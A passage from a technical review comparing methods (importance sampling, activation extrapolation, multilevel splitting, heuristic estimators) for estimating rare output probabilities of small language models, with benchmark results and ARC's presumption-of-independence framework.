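| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
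|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

ITGIS had the lowest loss on the 1-layer model, and MHIS had the lowest on the other two. Both beat QLD at every size. QLD clearly beat GLD, which did only slightly better than the constant baseline. Wu and Hilton saw the same general pattern on the four distributions they held back as on the four they used during development, so overfitting probably doesn't explain it.

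All of these scores are far from 0, the perfect score. On the 4-layer model, MHIS had a 44% lower loss than the constant, ITGIS 27%, QLD 18% and GLD 5%. The largest reduction at any model size was 45%, for ITGIS on the 1-layer model.

### What the losses mean for a user

Any given loss corresponds to two possible errors, one in each direction. Solving the Itakura–Saito formula for the error gives:

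| Loss | Where it occurs | Factor if every estimate is too low | Factor if every estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | ITGIS, 1 layer | 3.7 | 9.6 |
| 1.48 | MHIS, 4 layers | 3.8 | 11 |
| 2.16 | QLD, 4 layers | 4.7 | 23 |
| 2.62 | Best constant, 4 layers | 5.3 | 36 |

Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day and a developer estimates the probability of some bad output at $10^{-7}$. The developer would expect 100 bad outputs a day. If the estimate has a loss of 1.48, the real number is either about 380 or about 9. If the loss is 2.62, the real number is either about 530 or about 3.

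These factors assume that every estimate is wrong by the same amount in the same direction. The benchmark's errors can't have been like that, because the fit would have removed them. What remains is scatter, with some estimates too high and others too low. The fit also determines where the scatter is centered. It has already chosen the best scale for a method's estimates, so multiplying them all by another number can't lower the average loss. Setting the derivative with respect to that number to zero shows that $p/q$ must average exactly 1. With a bar for the average over tokens, the loss then simplifies to

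$$\overline{\left(\frac{p}{q}\right)} - \overline{\ln\frac{p}{q}} - 1 = \overline{\ln\frac{q}{p}}.$$

So a loss of 1.48 means that the fitted estimates were too high by a geometric mean factor of $e^{1.48} \approx 4.4$ over tokens. This is approximate because Wu and Hilton scored each token with constants fitted to the other tokens. The fit leaves most estimates too high because the loss penalizes large underestimates heavily.

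The loss also gives a rough idea of the spread of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale and $p/q$ averages 1, the variance of $\ln(p/q)$ is twice the loss. At a loss of 1.48, 95% of the true probabilities would lie between about 1/130 of the estimate and 6.6 times it. For the developer with an estimate of $10^{-7}$, that is anywhere from less than one bad output a day to about 660.

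The top of this interval is about 850 times the bottom, while the most common targets in the benchmark are only 10,000 times as likely as the rarest. An estimate this uncertain could help a developer decide which of many rare behaviors to investigate first, but it is a poor basis for deciding that a particular behavior is rare enough to accept. Even this accuracy depends on a correction that the developer would have no way to fit.

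### What the constant baseline represents

The constant stands in for naive sampling, whose estimates are nearly all 0 before the fit. The best constant is the mean of the true probabilities, so by the formula above, its loss is the logarithm of the ratio of their arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. This loss depends only on how spread out the true probabilities are. The rise from 2.49 to 2.62 therefore comes from slightly different sets of target tokens, not from how well sampling works on deeper models.

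The best constant has a large advantage because it is chosen with knowledge of the answers. For tokens spaced evenly on a log scale between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, its loss is 2.38. A tester who saw no hits in 65,536 samples and reported the 95% upper bound, $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, for every token would have a loss of about 5.2. Guessing the middle of the range, $10^{-7}$, would give a loss of about 9.9, because it underestimates the most common tokens by up to a factor of 100.

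In another respect, the constant slightly understates how well naive sampling can do. Judging from the benchmark's counts, about 4% of the targets would appear at least once in 65,536 samples, mostly the more common ones. The fit could give these targets a higher probability than the rest. A rough calculation gives a loss of 2.44 with this change, compared with 2.60 for a constant on the same tokens.

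That improvement of 0.16 is larger than GLD's lead over the constant, which is only 0.09 to 0.14, so fitting a bell curve to the logit gap may be no more informative than counting hits in the same 65,536 runs. The other three methods have larger average leads, so this adjustment wouldn't change their standing.

### Results by input distribution

The losses differed widely between input distributions, which the averages don't show. On the 4-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on icl, the distribution of prompts like "A for American". That is equivalent to estimates 2.4 times too low or 3.6 times too high. ITGIS had a loss of 2.30 on the same tokens, equivalent to 4.9 times too low or 26 times too high.

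The structure of these prompts may explain part of the gap. The letters in the list spell ARCTHEORY, and the last item begins with a random letter. If that letter has already appeared, the model may repeat the word that followed it earlier. The effect of the earlier word then depends on the final letter, and ITGIS's average gradients tend to miss this kind of interaction.

MHIS did much worse on the Spanish tokens. On the 4-layer model, its loss there was 2.19, compared with 1.77 for QLD, although QLD had the higher loss on average. Averaged over the three model sizes, ITGIS did much better than MHIS on spanish, while MHIS did better on hex and icl. On the 4-layer model, QLD barely beat the constant on camel and hex, so recombining 65,536 activations gave almost no information about which targets were rarer in those two distributions.

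The best method on average can therefore be a bad choice for a particular set of inputs. A developer could compare the methods on tokens common enough to measure by ordinary sampling, much as Wu and Hilton chose their temperatures, but the method that does best on those might not be the best for tokens a thousand times rarer.

### The effect of depth

ITGIS led MHIS by 0.18 on the 1-layer model but trailed it by 0.05 on the 2-layer model and 0.44 on the 4-layer model. Wu and Hilton believe ITGIS fell behind because larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and more often respond to combinations of tokens, which ITGIS's linear scores can miss.

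The losses are consistent with this explanation. As depth increased, the loss for ITGIS rose from 1.37 to 1.70 to 1.92, as one would expect if its linear scores became less useful. The loss for MHIS went from 1.55 to 1.65 to 1.48, so the gap between the two methods opened mainly because ITGIS got worse.

Still, three networks are weak evidence for a trend. Three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six. Depth is the obvious explanation because the networks share a hidden dimension, a vocabulary and training data, but there is only one network of each depth, so a quirk of the 4-layer network could produce the same pattern. Wu and Hilton also selected the targets and tuned the temperatures separately for each network.

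The icl distribution accounts for about half of the gap between ITGIS and MHIS at four layers. Without it, the average losses would be about 1.87 for ITGIS and 1.61 for MHIS, and the gap would shrink from 0.44 to about 0.25. MHIS would still have the lower average loss, but the gap would be much smaller than the differences between input distributions.

MHIS also records 50% more samples than ITGIS at every depth, so this advantage can't easily explain why the gap changed. But it makes the 0.05 lead on the 2-layer model too small to count as a win.

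QLD also got worse with depth, from 1.70 to 2.16. Wu and Hilton's explanation doesn't obviously cover this, because QLD makes no linear approximation to the layers that produce the final activation. When Parulekar and Liu ran a corrected version of QLD and scored it without a fit, its average SPB loss fell with depth at $\alpha = 1.5$. But at $\alpha = 2$, the setting closest to Itakura–Saito, the loss was more than 100 times higher on the 2-layer and 4-layer models than on the 1-layer model.

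The best argument for the trend is that MHIS's random walk has to find inputs with a high target logit, and that search could become harder in a deeper network. Modern models can have more than a hundred layers, and these results don't indicate how well MHIS would work on them.

### The check with log-space squared error

Wu and Hilton repeated the comparison with squared error in log space and got qualitatively the same results. ITGIS again did better than MHIS on the 1-layer model and worse on the 2-layer and 4-layer models.

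This loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so the agreement is evidence that the ranking doesn't come from the Itakura–Saito loss's heavier penalty for underestimates. The agreement also makes it less likely that a few severe underestimates decided the order of the methods.

The check can't test the effect of the fit, because Wu and Hilton refitted the constants for the new loss, which changes the estimates. For example, under log-space squared error, the best constant estimate is the geometric mean of the true probabilities instead of the arithmetic mean, so for tokens spaced evenly on a log scale it falls from $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$. You can't tell from either set of scores whether a method's original estimates were at the right level.

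### What depends on the fit

In the 2024 comparison, after the fit had corrected all the estimates, ITGIS and MHIS separated rare tokens from more common ones better than QLD did, on average over the distributions and networks tested. The comparison doesn't show that their uncorrected estimates were more accurate.

The main reason is how the fit treats zeros. Suppose a method returns 0 for every token with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-8}$ and is accurate for all the others. The fit would replace the zeros with roughly $3.9 \times 10^{-9}$, the mean of that group if the tokens are evenly spaced on a log scale. The average loss on those tokens would be only about 0.21, lower than any figure in the results above. The low loss is partly justified, because failing to find a triggering input does indicate that a token is rare, but the method's uncorrected estimates for those tokens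 would still be 0.

The fit affects the order of the two importance sampling methods less than it affects their lead over QLD. In Parulekar and Liu's scores without a fit, ITGIS still beat MHIS on the 1-layer model and lost to it on the 4-layer model, but QLD beat both on average at all three sizes. Part of that reversal may come from the bug they fixed in QLD, and the size of the penalty for a zero is partly arbitrary. A reply in the online discussion *What is your opinion on the Low Probability Estimation paper* interpreted the 2024 ranking to mean that the paper is a negative result for ARC's agenda, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. The reversal still weakens that interpretation, despite these caveats.

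## Multilevel splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu designed Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS) to avoid two failures of the 2024 methods. ITGIS and MHIS return zeros when their searches find no triggering input, and QLD makes errors because it recombines parts of an activation that aren't independent. Like QLD, GA-AMLS works on activations and needs no triggering input. It fits a distribution to sampled activations, then moves a population of points through that distribution toward the region where the model outputs the target token.

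### A product of easier probabilities

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. Give every sample a score $s$ that rises as the sample gets closer to the event, and choose increasing thresholds $L_1 < \dots < L_K$, the last of which marks the event itself. A sample that passes the last threshold has passed all the others too, so

$$\Pr[s \ge L_K] = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr[s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}], \qquad L_0 = -\infty.$$

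If half of the samples that pass one threshold also pass the next, 23 thresholds give a probability of $2^{-23} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. A few thousand samples are enough to measure each factor of one half.

*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) identifies two practical difficulties, estimating each factor efficiently and choosing the thresholds. Estimating a factor requires samples that pass the previous threshold, and after a few rounds these are too rare to draw directly. Splitting produces more of them by copying the samples that pass each threshold, then moving the copies at random while keeping them above it. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) explains that the adaptive version chooses each threshold so that a fixed share of the samples passes it.

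Webb and colleagues applied adaptive splitting to image classifiers in 2019, moving samples by slightly changing the input. Text can't be changed in such small steps, so Parulekar and Liu move activations instead.

### One run of the algorithm

GA-AMLS first runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs, records each activation just before the final LayerNorm, and whitens the results. It then models the whitened activations with a prior distribution $\pi$. Under $\pi$, each of the 512 coordinates follows a Student-t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. A value more than 6 units from the center occurs about once in 550 draws, compared with once in 500 million for a standard Gaussian.

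The score of a whitened activation $u$ is

$$s(u) = \ell_t(u) - \max_{j \ne t} \ell_j(u),$$

where $\ell_j(u)$ is the logit of token $j$ after converting $u$ back to the original coordinates and passing it through LayerNorm and the unembedding. The score is positive when the target token wins, so the last threshold is 0. ITGIS and MHIS look only at the target's logit, but this score also falls when a rival's logit rises.

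For each target token, the algorithm starts with an estimate of 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. Pick 2,000 of the recorded activations at random.
2. Compute their scores and set the next threshold at the 60th percentile, or at 0 if the percentile is higher than that.
3. Multiply the estimate by the share of points that pass. This is 40% in every round except possibly the last.
4. Discard the points that fail, and copy survivors at random until there are 2,000 points again.
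5. Try to move each point 900 times, keeping it above the threshold.
6. Return to step 2, unless the threshold has reached 0.

For a token of probability $10^{-7}$, if 40% of the points pass in each of the first 17 rounds, the estimate after those rounds is $0.4^{17} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-7}$. A final round in which 58% of the points pass brings it to $10^{-7}$.

The moves in step 5 separate the copies from one another. Each one is a Langevin step, which combines a pull toward more probable activations with random noise:

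$$u' = u + h\,\nabla \log \pi(u) + \sqrt{2h}\,\xi.$$

Here $h$ is the step size and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. For a coordinate with value $u_d$, the gradient of this prior is $-6u_d/(5 + u_d^2)$. It pulls the coordinate toward 0 with strength 1 at $u_d = 1$ and only 0.57 at $u_d = 10$, where a Gaussian's pull would be 10, so extreme values can persist. The gradient contains no information about the target token, so only the thresholds move the population toward the target.

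If the proposed point scores below the current threshold, the algorithm rejects it at once. Otherwise it accepts the move with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\pi(u')\,\phi(u \mid u')}{\pi(u)\,\phi(u' \mid u)}\right),$$

where $\phi(u' \mid u)$ is the density for proposing $u'$ from $u$. This is the Metropolis–Hastings correction that MHIS uses. After enough moves, the points follow the prior restricted to activations above the threshold.

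Very small steps hardly separate the copies, and very large ones are nearly always rejected. The algorithm therefore adjusts the step size $h$ during the first 126 moves of each round, multiplying it by $\exp(0.1(\bar{r} - 0.57))$ after each move, where $\bar{r}$ is the share of proposals accepted. At 80% acceptance, for example, $h$ grows by 2.3%. The target of 57% is the theoretical optimum for this kind of step in high dimensions. For the rest of the round $h$ stays fixed, because the correction is valid only if the step size doesn't keep changing in response to the points.

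When Parulekar and Liu tuned the method, a Student-t prior consistently did better than a Gaussian one across input distributions and model sizes. Langevin steps also did better than random-walk moves, which lack the gradient term, even though the Langevin sampler used only 750 moves per round and the random walk used 1,500.

### Independence among all the coordinates

Parulekar and Liu present GA-AMLS as a replacement for QLD's independence assumption, but its prior assumes more independence than QLD does. QLD treats one direction, chosen for the target token, as independent of everything else. It takes the other 511 dimensions from real activations, which preserves any dependence among them. GA-AMLS treats all 512 whitened coordinates as independent of one another and replaces their sampled values with a standard curve. It uses the real activations only for the mean, the covariance and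 the starting points.

This assumption also makes the estimate depend on an arbitrary choice of whitening matrix. Rotating a set of whitened coordinates gives another equally valid set. Independent standard Gaussian coordinates remain independent after any rotation, but independent Student-t coordinates generally don't. GA-AMLS can therefore give different estimates for the same model and inputs.

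### Results on the benchmark

Parulekar and Liu tested the four methods on the 2024 benchmark and scored their raw estimates with the SPB loss, which stays finite at 0. These are the average losses over the eight input distributions, with no extra weight for rarer tokens:

| $\alpha$ | Layers | GA-AMLS | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 225 | 456 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 50.8 | 53.7 | 443 | 453 |
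| 1.5 | 4 | 27.6 | 47.0 | 707 | 380 |
| 2 | 1 | 670 | 7.87 | 83,800 | 312,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 20,500 | 2,017 | 338,000 | 285,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 4,547 | 857 | 538,000 | 279,000 |

At $\alpha = 1.5$, which penalizes overestimates and underestimates almost equally, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the 2-layer model. It beat QLD on 20 of the 24 pairs of model and distribution, all except hex and english on the two larger models. The 2-layer tie is due to hex alone. Without it, the average losses would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

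At $\alpha = 2$, which penalizes underestimates much more, QLD beat GA-AMLS on all 24 pairs. Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal with older losses, where GA-AMLS did better under log-space squared error and QLD under Itakura–Saito.

None of these raw estimates are accurate enough to use as probabilities. If a method were wrong by the same factor on every token, a loss of 17.3 at $\alpha = 1.5$ would mean a factor of about 110. A constant estimate of $10^{-7}$ would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100 on this benchmark, so its loss could not exceed 16.2. Judging from the benchmark's counts, its loss would average about 4.6. The lowest loss any of the four methods achieved on any pair was 6.2. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since choosing $10^{-7}$ requires knowing the range of the answers, and a constant estimate doesn't distinguish between tokens. But a developer with only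 GA-AMLS's estimate of a token's probability should expect it to be wrong by a large factor.

### Bias and scatter

QLD does well at $\alpha = 2$ because its estimates are too high. Overestimating by a large factor $m$ adds only about $\ln m - 1$ to the loss at this setting. On the 1-layer model, QLD's losses ranged from 3.8 to 6.2 on every distribution except hex. If nearly all of those estimates were too high, they were too high by a geometric mean factor of roughly 120 to 1,300, depending on the distribution.

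GA-AMLS's estimates center closer to the true probabilities than QLD's but vary more. Parulekar and Liu measured errors in powers of ten and found that their standard deviation across tokens was 0.7 to 3.1 for GA-AMLS and 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD, depending on the model and distribution. Some severe underestimates dominate GA-AMLS's loss at $\alpha = 2$. The hex distribution contributes 93% of that loss on the 2-layer model.

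Random variation between runs explains little of this scatter. In the same five-run test that Parulekar and Liu ran on QLD, GA-AMLS's estimates for a typical token had a standard deviation of at most 0.10 powers of ten, or about 26%. That is close to what theory predicts, since ideal splitting with 2,000 points and 18 rounds has a relative error of about 12%. Getting the same answer from repeated runs is therefore very little evidence that the answer is right.

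A fit like the one used in 2024 would remove any uniform bias from QLD's estimates, but not the token-to-token scatter from GA-AMLS's. With such a fit, QLD might have the lower loss even at $\alpha = 1.5$.

### Importance sampling without repaired zeros

ITGIS and MHIS had the two highest average losses for every model at both values of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, ITGIS beat QLD on only two of the 24 pairs (icl on the 1-layer and 2-layer models), and MHIS beat QLD on none. In Parulekar and Liu's plots, both methods return many zeros for the rarest tokens.

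A program that returned 0 for every token would have an average loss of about 600 at $\alpha = 1.5$, by a rough calculation from the benchmark's counts. MHIS did somewhat better, but ITGIS averaged 707 on the 4-layer model, so by this measure its raw estimates there were no better than zeros.

Wu and Hilton had ranked both methods above QLD. The fit can explain the difference, because the 2024 ranking used fitted estimates and the 2026 ranking used raw ones. On the 1-layer model, removing the fit raised the loss from 1.37 to about 84,000 for ITGIS, and from 1.70 to 7.87 for QLD. The fit corrects estimates of zero, so it helps importance sampling far more than it helps QLD. The loss function can't explain the difference, because the SPB loss at $\alpha = 2$ is the Itakura–Saito loss apart from the small shift that keeps it finite.

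### The rerun without the noisiest targets

The reference probabilities of the rarest tokens are noisy, so Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison using only targets with at least 20 hits in the original count, and again with at least 50. In these comparisons, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at $\alpha = 1.5$. On the 2-layer model, QLD had an average loss of about 38 on targets with at least 20 hits, compared with 45 for GA-AMLS. Parulekar and Liu claimed in an earlier version of the paper that GA-AMLS significantly outperformed every other method under symmetric losses, but dropped that claim in the revision.

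The filter probably changed the result mainly by removing the tokens that QLD overestimates most, rather than by reducing noise. On targets with fewer than 20 hits, QLD's loss was between 95 and 139, depending on the model, and GA-AMLS's was 18 or 19. Reference values that are typically off by less than a factor of two can't produce a gap that large.

On the most common targets, those with at least 2,000 hits, QLD had a lower loss than GA-AMLS on both the 2-layer model (15 against 89) and the 4-layer model (10 against 31). A near-zero estimate adds more to the loss when the true probability is higher, so fewer than 30 such estimates among the 516 most common targets could account for GA-AMLS's entire loss of 89 on the 2-layer model. When Parulekar and Liu gave extra weight to rarer tokens at $\alpha = 1.5$, GA-AMLS still beat QLD after both filters.

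### When the prior is wrong

Splitting estimates the probability that activations drawn from a given prior lie in the region where the model outputs the target. In the ideal case, this estimate is unbiased for the probability under the prior. But splitting can't correct the prior, and real activations may reach that region more or less often than the prior predicts.

Parulekar and Liu checked whether the worst underestimates occurred because the points had not moved enough. Acceptance rates were near 57% even in those runs. In the runs they examined, a point's score became nearly unrelated to its earlier value within tens of moves, and each round had 900. They concluded that a mismatch between the prior and the real activations was the more likely cause. However, the score is a single number, so it could change quickly even if the points failed to reach some part of the region.

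Changing the prior had a large effect on the estimates for hex, a distribution they had used during development. For 12 hex tokens on the 2-layer model, the number of estimates at least 1,000 times too low was zero with 3 degrees of freedom, one with the standard 5, six with 10, and 11 with a Gaussian. Estimates for the colon and english distributions were much less sensitive to the prior.

They attribute this to the heavier tails, but the width of the prior may also matter. The published pseudocode gives every coordinate a scale of 1, so a Student-t prior with 5 degrees of freedom has a variance of 5/3, while the whitened activations have a variance of 1. If the code also uses a scale of 1, a shift of 5 standard deviations in the data is only 3.9 standard deviations under the prior. Along a direction that mixes many coordinates, the prior is close to Gaussian, and the probability of such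 a shift would rise from $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ to about $5.4 \times 10^{-5}$, nearly 200 times higher. With 3 degrees of freedom, the variance is 3 and the effect is larger. An experiment that held the variance at 1 while changing the tails would separate the two explanations.

Parulekar and Liu also tried a prior in which an extreme value in one coordinate makes extreme values in the others more likely. This eliminated the one severe underestimate among the 12 hex tokens, which is consistent with their view that independent coordinates are a real weakness, but a single token is little evidence.

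GA-AMLS needs only sampled inputs, not a formula for their probabilities, so in principle it could work on natural prompts. So far its only results are for the benchmark's three small models and artificial inputs. It also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target. When it gives a high estimate, the tester has activations but no input to inspect, and there may be no text that produces those activations. Parulekar and Liu therefore advise checking its estimates against tests on real inputs, and warn that the estimates are not certified bounds on how often a model will fail.

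## Estimates that presume independence

All the methods described so far, including those that don't need to see the target token, run the model on sampled inputs. ARC's larger aim is to calculate a rare probability from a network's weights and structure. The calculation starts by assuming the quantities involved are independent, and the estimate changes whenever someone finds a dependency between them.

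### Three conditions

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. A catastrophe detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. Each one holds on one input in a million, so the probability of a catastrophe is $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. It would take about $10^{18}$ samples to see one catastrophe, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about a million samples each, or 3 million in all.

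These sample sizes would yield only about one hit per condition, so the estimate would be rough. Measuring each condition to within 10% would give a final error of about 17% and take 300 million samples in total, still far fewer than $10^{18}$.

The saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If the first two always hold on the same inputs and the third is independent of both, the true probability is $10^{-12}$, and the default estimate is a million times too low. A tester who checked all three conditions on the same 3 million inputs would probably notice this, because the first two would hold on the same few inputs.

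A weaker link is harder to detect. If the second condition holds on one in 1,000 of the inputs where the first one holds, the true probability is $10^{-15}$, still 1,000 times the default. But the first condition would hold on only about three of the 3 million inputs, and the chance that the second holds on at least one of those is about 0.3%. To find this link with little compute, the tester would have to derive it from the structure of the network.

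### Revising the default

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, state the general rule. If you have estimates for the probabilities of $A$ and $B$ but know nothing about how they are related, estimate

$$\Pr[A \text{ and } B] \approx \Pr[A]\Pr[B],$$

and revise this if you later notice a connection. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with essentially the same rule. Arguments of this kind are common in mathematics and physics. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions one for Fermat's last theorem and another that estimates how often certain patterns appear in Conway's Game of Life.

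Wu uses the number of completed Sudoku grids to show how such an estimate can go wrong. Each of a grid's 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9, and a random filling satisfies each of these 27 constraints with probability $9!/9^9 \approx 0.00094$. If all 27 were independent, the expected number of valid grids would be $9^{81} \times (9!/9^9)^{27} \approx 0.00003$. Wu's second estimate considers only fillings whose boxes are correct and treats the row and column constraints as independent among those fillings. This gives about 15,000. The true number is about $6.67 \times 10^{21}$.

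Most of the remaining gap has a simple cause. Three correct boxes side by side contain each digit three times, so if two of the three rows that cross them are correct, the third must be correct too. The second estimate charges for that third row as if it were a separate coincidence, and does the same with columns. Correcting this, and then counting exactly how often the rows are all correct together, gives:

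| Treated as independent | Estimated number of grids |
|---|---|
| All 27 constraints | 0.00003 |
| 18 rows and columns, given correct boxes | 15,000 |
| The same, without the 6 redundant constraints | $2.9 \times 10^{19}$ |
| All the rows together and all the columns together | $6.66 \times 10^{21}$ |

The last estimate still presumes that rows and columns are independent, but it is only about 0.2% too low. The estimate of 15,000 was wrong by 17 orders of magnitude, and nothing in the calculation showed this.

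A probability calculated this way also doesn't include the chance of having missed something. Christiano and colleagues give the example of pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so presuming independence gives about $N/(\ln N)^2$ such pairs, and a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only pair is 2 and 3. Likewise, an estimate of $10^{-18}$ for the probability of a catastrophe doesn't justify that much confidence in the model's safety.

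### Heuristic estimators

ARC wants to turn this style of reasoning into an algorithm. A heuristic estimator $G$ is a program that takes a mathematical expression $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$, and returns a best guess $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ for the value of $Y$. The expression might be the probability that a network produces some output, and an argument might show that two parts of the network depend on the same input. The estimator only works out what the arguments imply, and finding them is a separate task.

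A small logic circuit shows the idea. Its three inputs are independent random bits, and its output is

$$(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ and } x_3).$$

Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so the default estimate for the output is 1/16. Given an argument that $x_2$ appears in both brackets, the estimator should raise the estimate to 1/8, the correct value.

A proof could establish with certainty that the probability is below some limit, but nobody may be able to find one for a large network, and a proof checker can't confirm a limit from an incomplete proof. A sample average is always available, but it is 0 until the event appears in the sample. A heuristic estimator always gives an estimate, which can be very small but above 0 even if the event never appears in a sample, but the estimate isn't guaranteed to be close to the true probability.

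It also treats samples very differently from a statistician. Suppose a circuit with $n$ input bits outputs 1 on all of the 100 inputs that someone has tried. A statistician would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. Wu argues that a heuristic estimator with no other information should count those 100 inputs as known and keep its default of 1/2 for all the others, for an estimate of

$$\frac{100 + \frac{1}{2}(2^n - 100)}{2^n} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{50}{2^n}.$$

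If a circuit with 20 input bits outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked, an estimator that presumes the other outputs average 0.5 puts the overall average at 0.50005. This seems unreasonable, because 100 ones in a row are overwhelming evidence of a pattern. ARC responds that if the circuit always outputs 1, there should be a short explanation, and the estimator should change its answer when given that explanation. The no-coincidence conjecture addresses whether such short explanations always exist.

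### Properties that are hard to combine

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- It gives the correct value for a constant.
- It is linear, so the estimate for $aX + bY$ is $a$ times the estimate for $X$ plus $b$ times the estimate for $Y$.
- It respects proofs. Given a proof that $Y \ge 0$, it never returns a negative estimate, whatever other arguments it receives.
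- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
- It estimates $XY$ as the product of its estimates for $X$ and $Y$ unless an argument connects them.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. An easy way to respect proofs is to return the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds, but this breaks linearity. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are complicated quantities, each equal to 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint estimate is 1/2 for each of $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. These estimates add up to 2, but exactly one of the four products is 1, so the true total is 1. A more serious candidate tracks selected correlations through a circuit, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

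No estimator could guarantee that every valid argument improves its estimate, and the list does not include this property. Suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ are each either 1 or −1, and the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that $A = 1$ should raise the estimate to 1. If $B$ and $C$ both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, so the proof doubles the error. Anyone who can choose which arguments the estimator receives may therefore be able to push it toward a wrong answer using only true statements.

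Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. With no information, each digit averages 4.5 and the estimate is 90. After a proof that the first digit is 5, it becomes 90.5, and after all 20 digits it reaches the true value of 78. Before seeing the first digit, the estimator should expect its next estimate to be 90, because if it expected anything else it should already have changed its answer. In general, if $\Pi'$ is part of a larger set of arguments $\Pi$,

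$$G(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi') = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

This property is called iterated estimation. A related property, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to assign zero correlation between its error on $Y$ and its estimates of other quantities from the same arguments. If the assigned correlation were not zero, adding a multiple of one of those other estimates could improve the estimate of $Y$.

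Both properties are difficult to use because they concern the estimator's estimates of its own output. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by detecting questions about itself and handling them as a special case, regardless of how well it handled other questions.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that refers only to actual errors. An estimator $f$ is accurate with respect to a predictor $X$ if

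$$\mathbb{E}_{Y}[(Y - f(Y))\,X] = 0,$$

where the average is over a specified distribution of similar problems. Ordinary linear regression produces an $f$ that is accurate for every predictor in the regression, so it looks like a natural way to combine several arguments into one estimate.

It ran into two obstacles, the first of which is the amount of computation required. For the basic problem of estimating the expected product of several correlated Gaussian variables, combining even two estimates by regression can be at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle. The researchers conjecture that no other efficient way of combining the estimates would be accurate either.

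The second obstacle is that accuracy can conflict with respect for proofs. The permanent of a square matrix is a sum of products of its entries, so a matrix of positive numbers always has a positive permanent. Regression on three simple predictors gives an accurate estimator for the permanent, but it sometimes returns negative values for positive matrices, just as a straight line fitted to positive data can go below zero. A natural alternative built from the same predictors avoids negative values but isn't accurate. Some other estimator might do both, but Christiano and colleagues concluded that defining good estimates by their accuracy over a distribution was unlikely to work.

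### Deduction-projection estimators

Wu's thesis studies deduction-projection estimators, a family of estimators for neural networks, rather than seeking a universal estimator. A deduction-projection estimator keeps a description of the network's activations and updates it from layer to layer. A deduction step calculates exactly how the next operation changes the description. A projection step then replaces the result with a simpler description, which introduces the only error in the final estimate but is needed because the exact description soon becomes too complicated to store.

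In covariance propagation, for example, the description is always a Gaussian. After each layer, the estimator calculates the mean and covariance of the new activations and keeps only the Gaussian with that mean and covariance. This discards everything else about the activations' distribution, which can matter a great deal for rare events.

When a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, is applied to a single standard Gaussian input $x$, the output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. Suppose a later layer responds only when this output is above 3. The true probability is $\Pr[x > 3] = 0.00135$. But 3 is about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives $4.2 \times 10^{-6}$, which is about 320 times too low.

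Wu describes activation extrapolation as based on simplified versions of these estimators. QLD has a single projection, at the last layer, where it treats the two parts of the final activation as independent. It gets its activations from sampled inputs, so it doesn't analyze the earlier layers. It also can't use an argument that the two parts are related.

### Competing with sampling

By 2025 ARC had a more concrete goal, which it calls the matching sampling principle. For any network, given suitable advice about its structure, an estimate calculated from that structure should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation.

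In the formal version, $M_\theta$ is a network with weights $\theta$, including any detector applied to its output. It receives a context $c$ and a random input $x$, and the task is to estimate its average output over $x$ for a given $c$. For every architecture $M$ there should be an estimator $G_M$, and for every set of weights there should be advice $\pi$, no longer than a constant multiple of the weights, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$:

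1. The estimator takes at most about as long as running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times.
2. Its average squared error satisfies
$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G_M(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$
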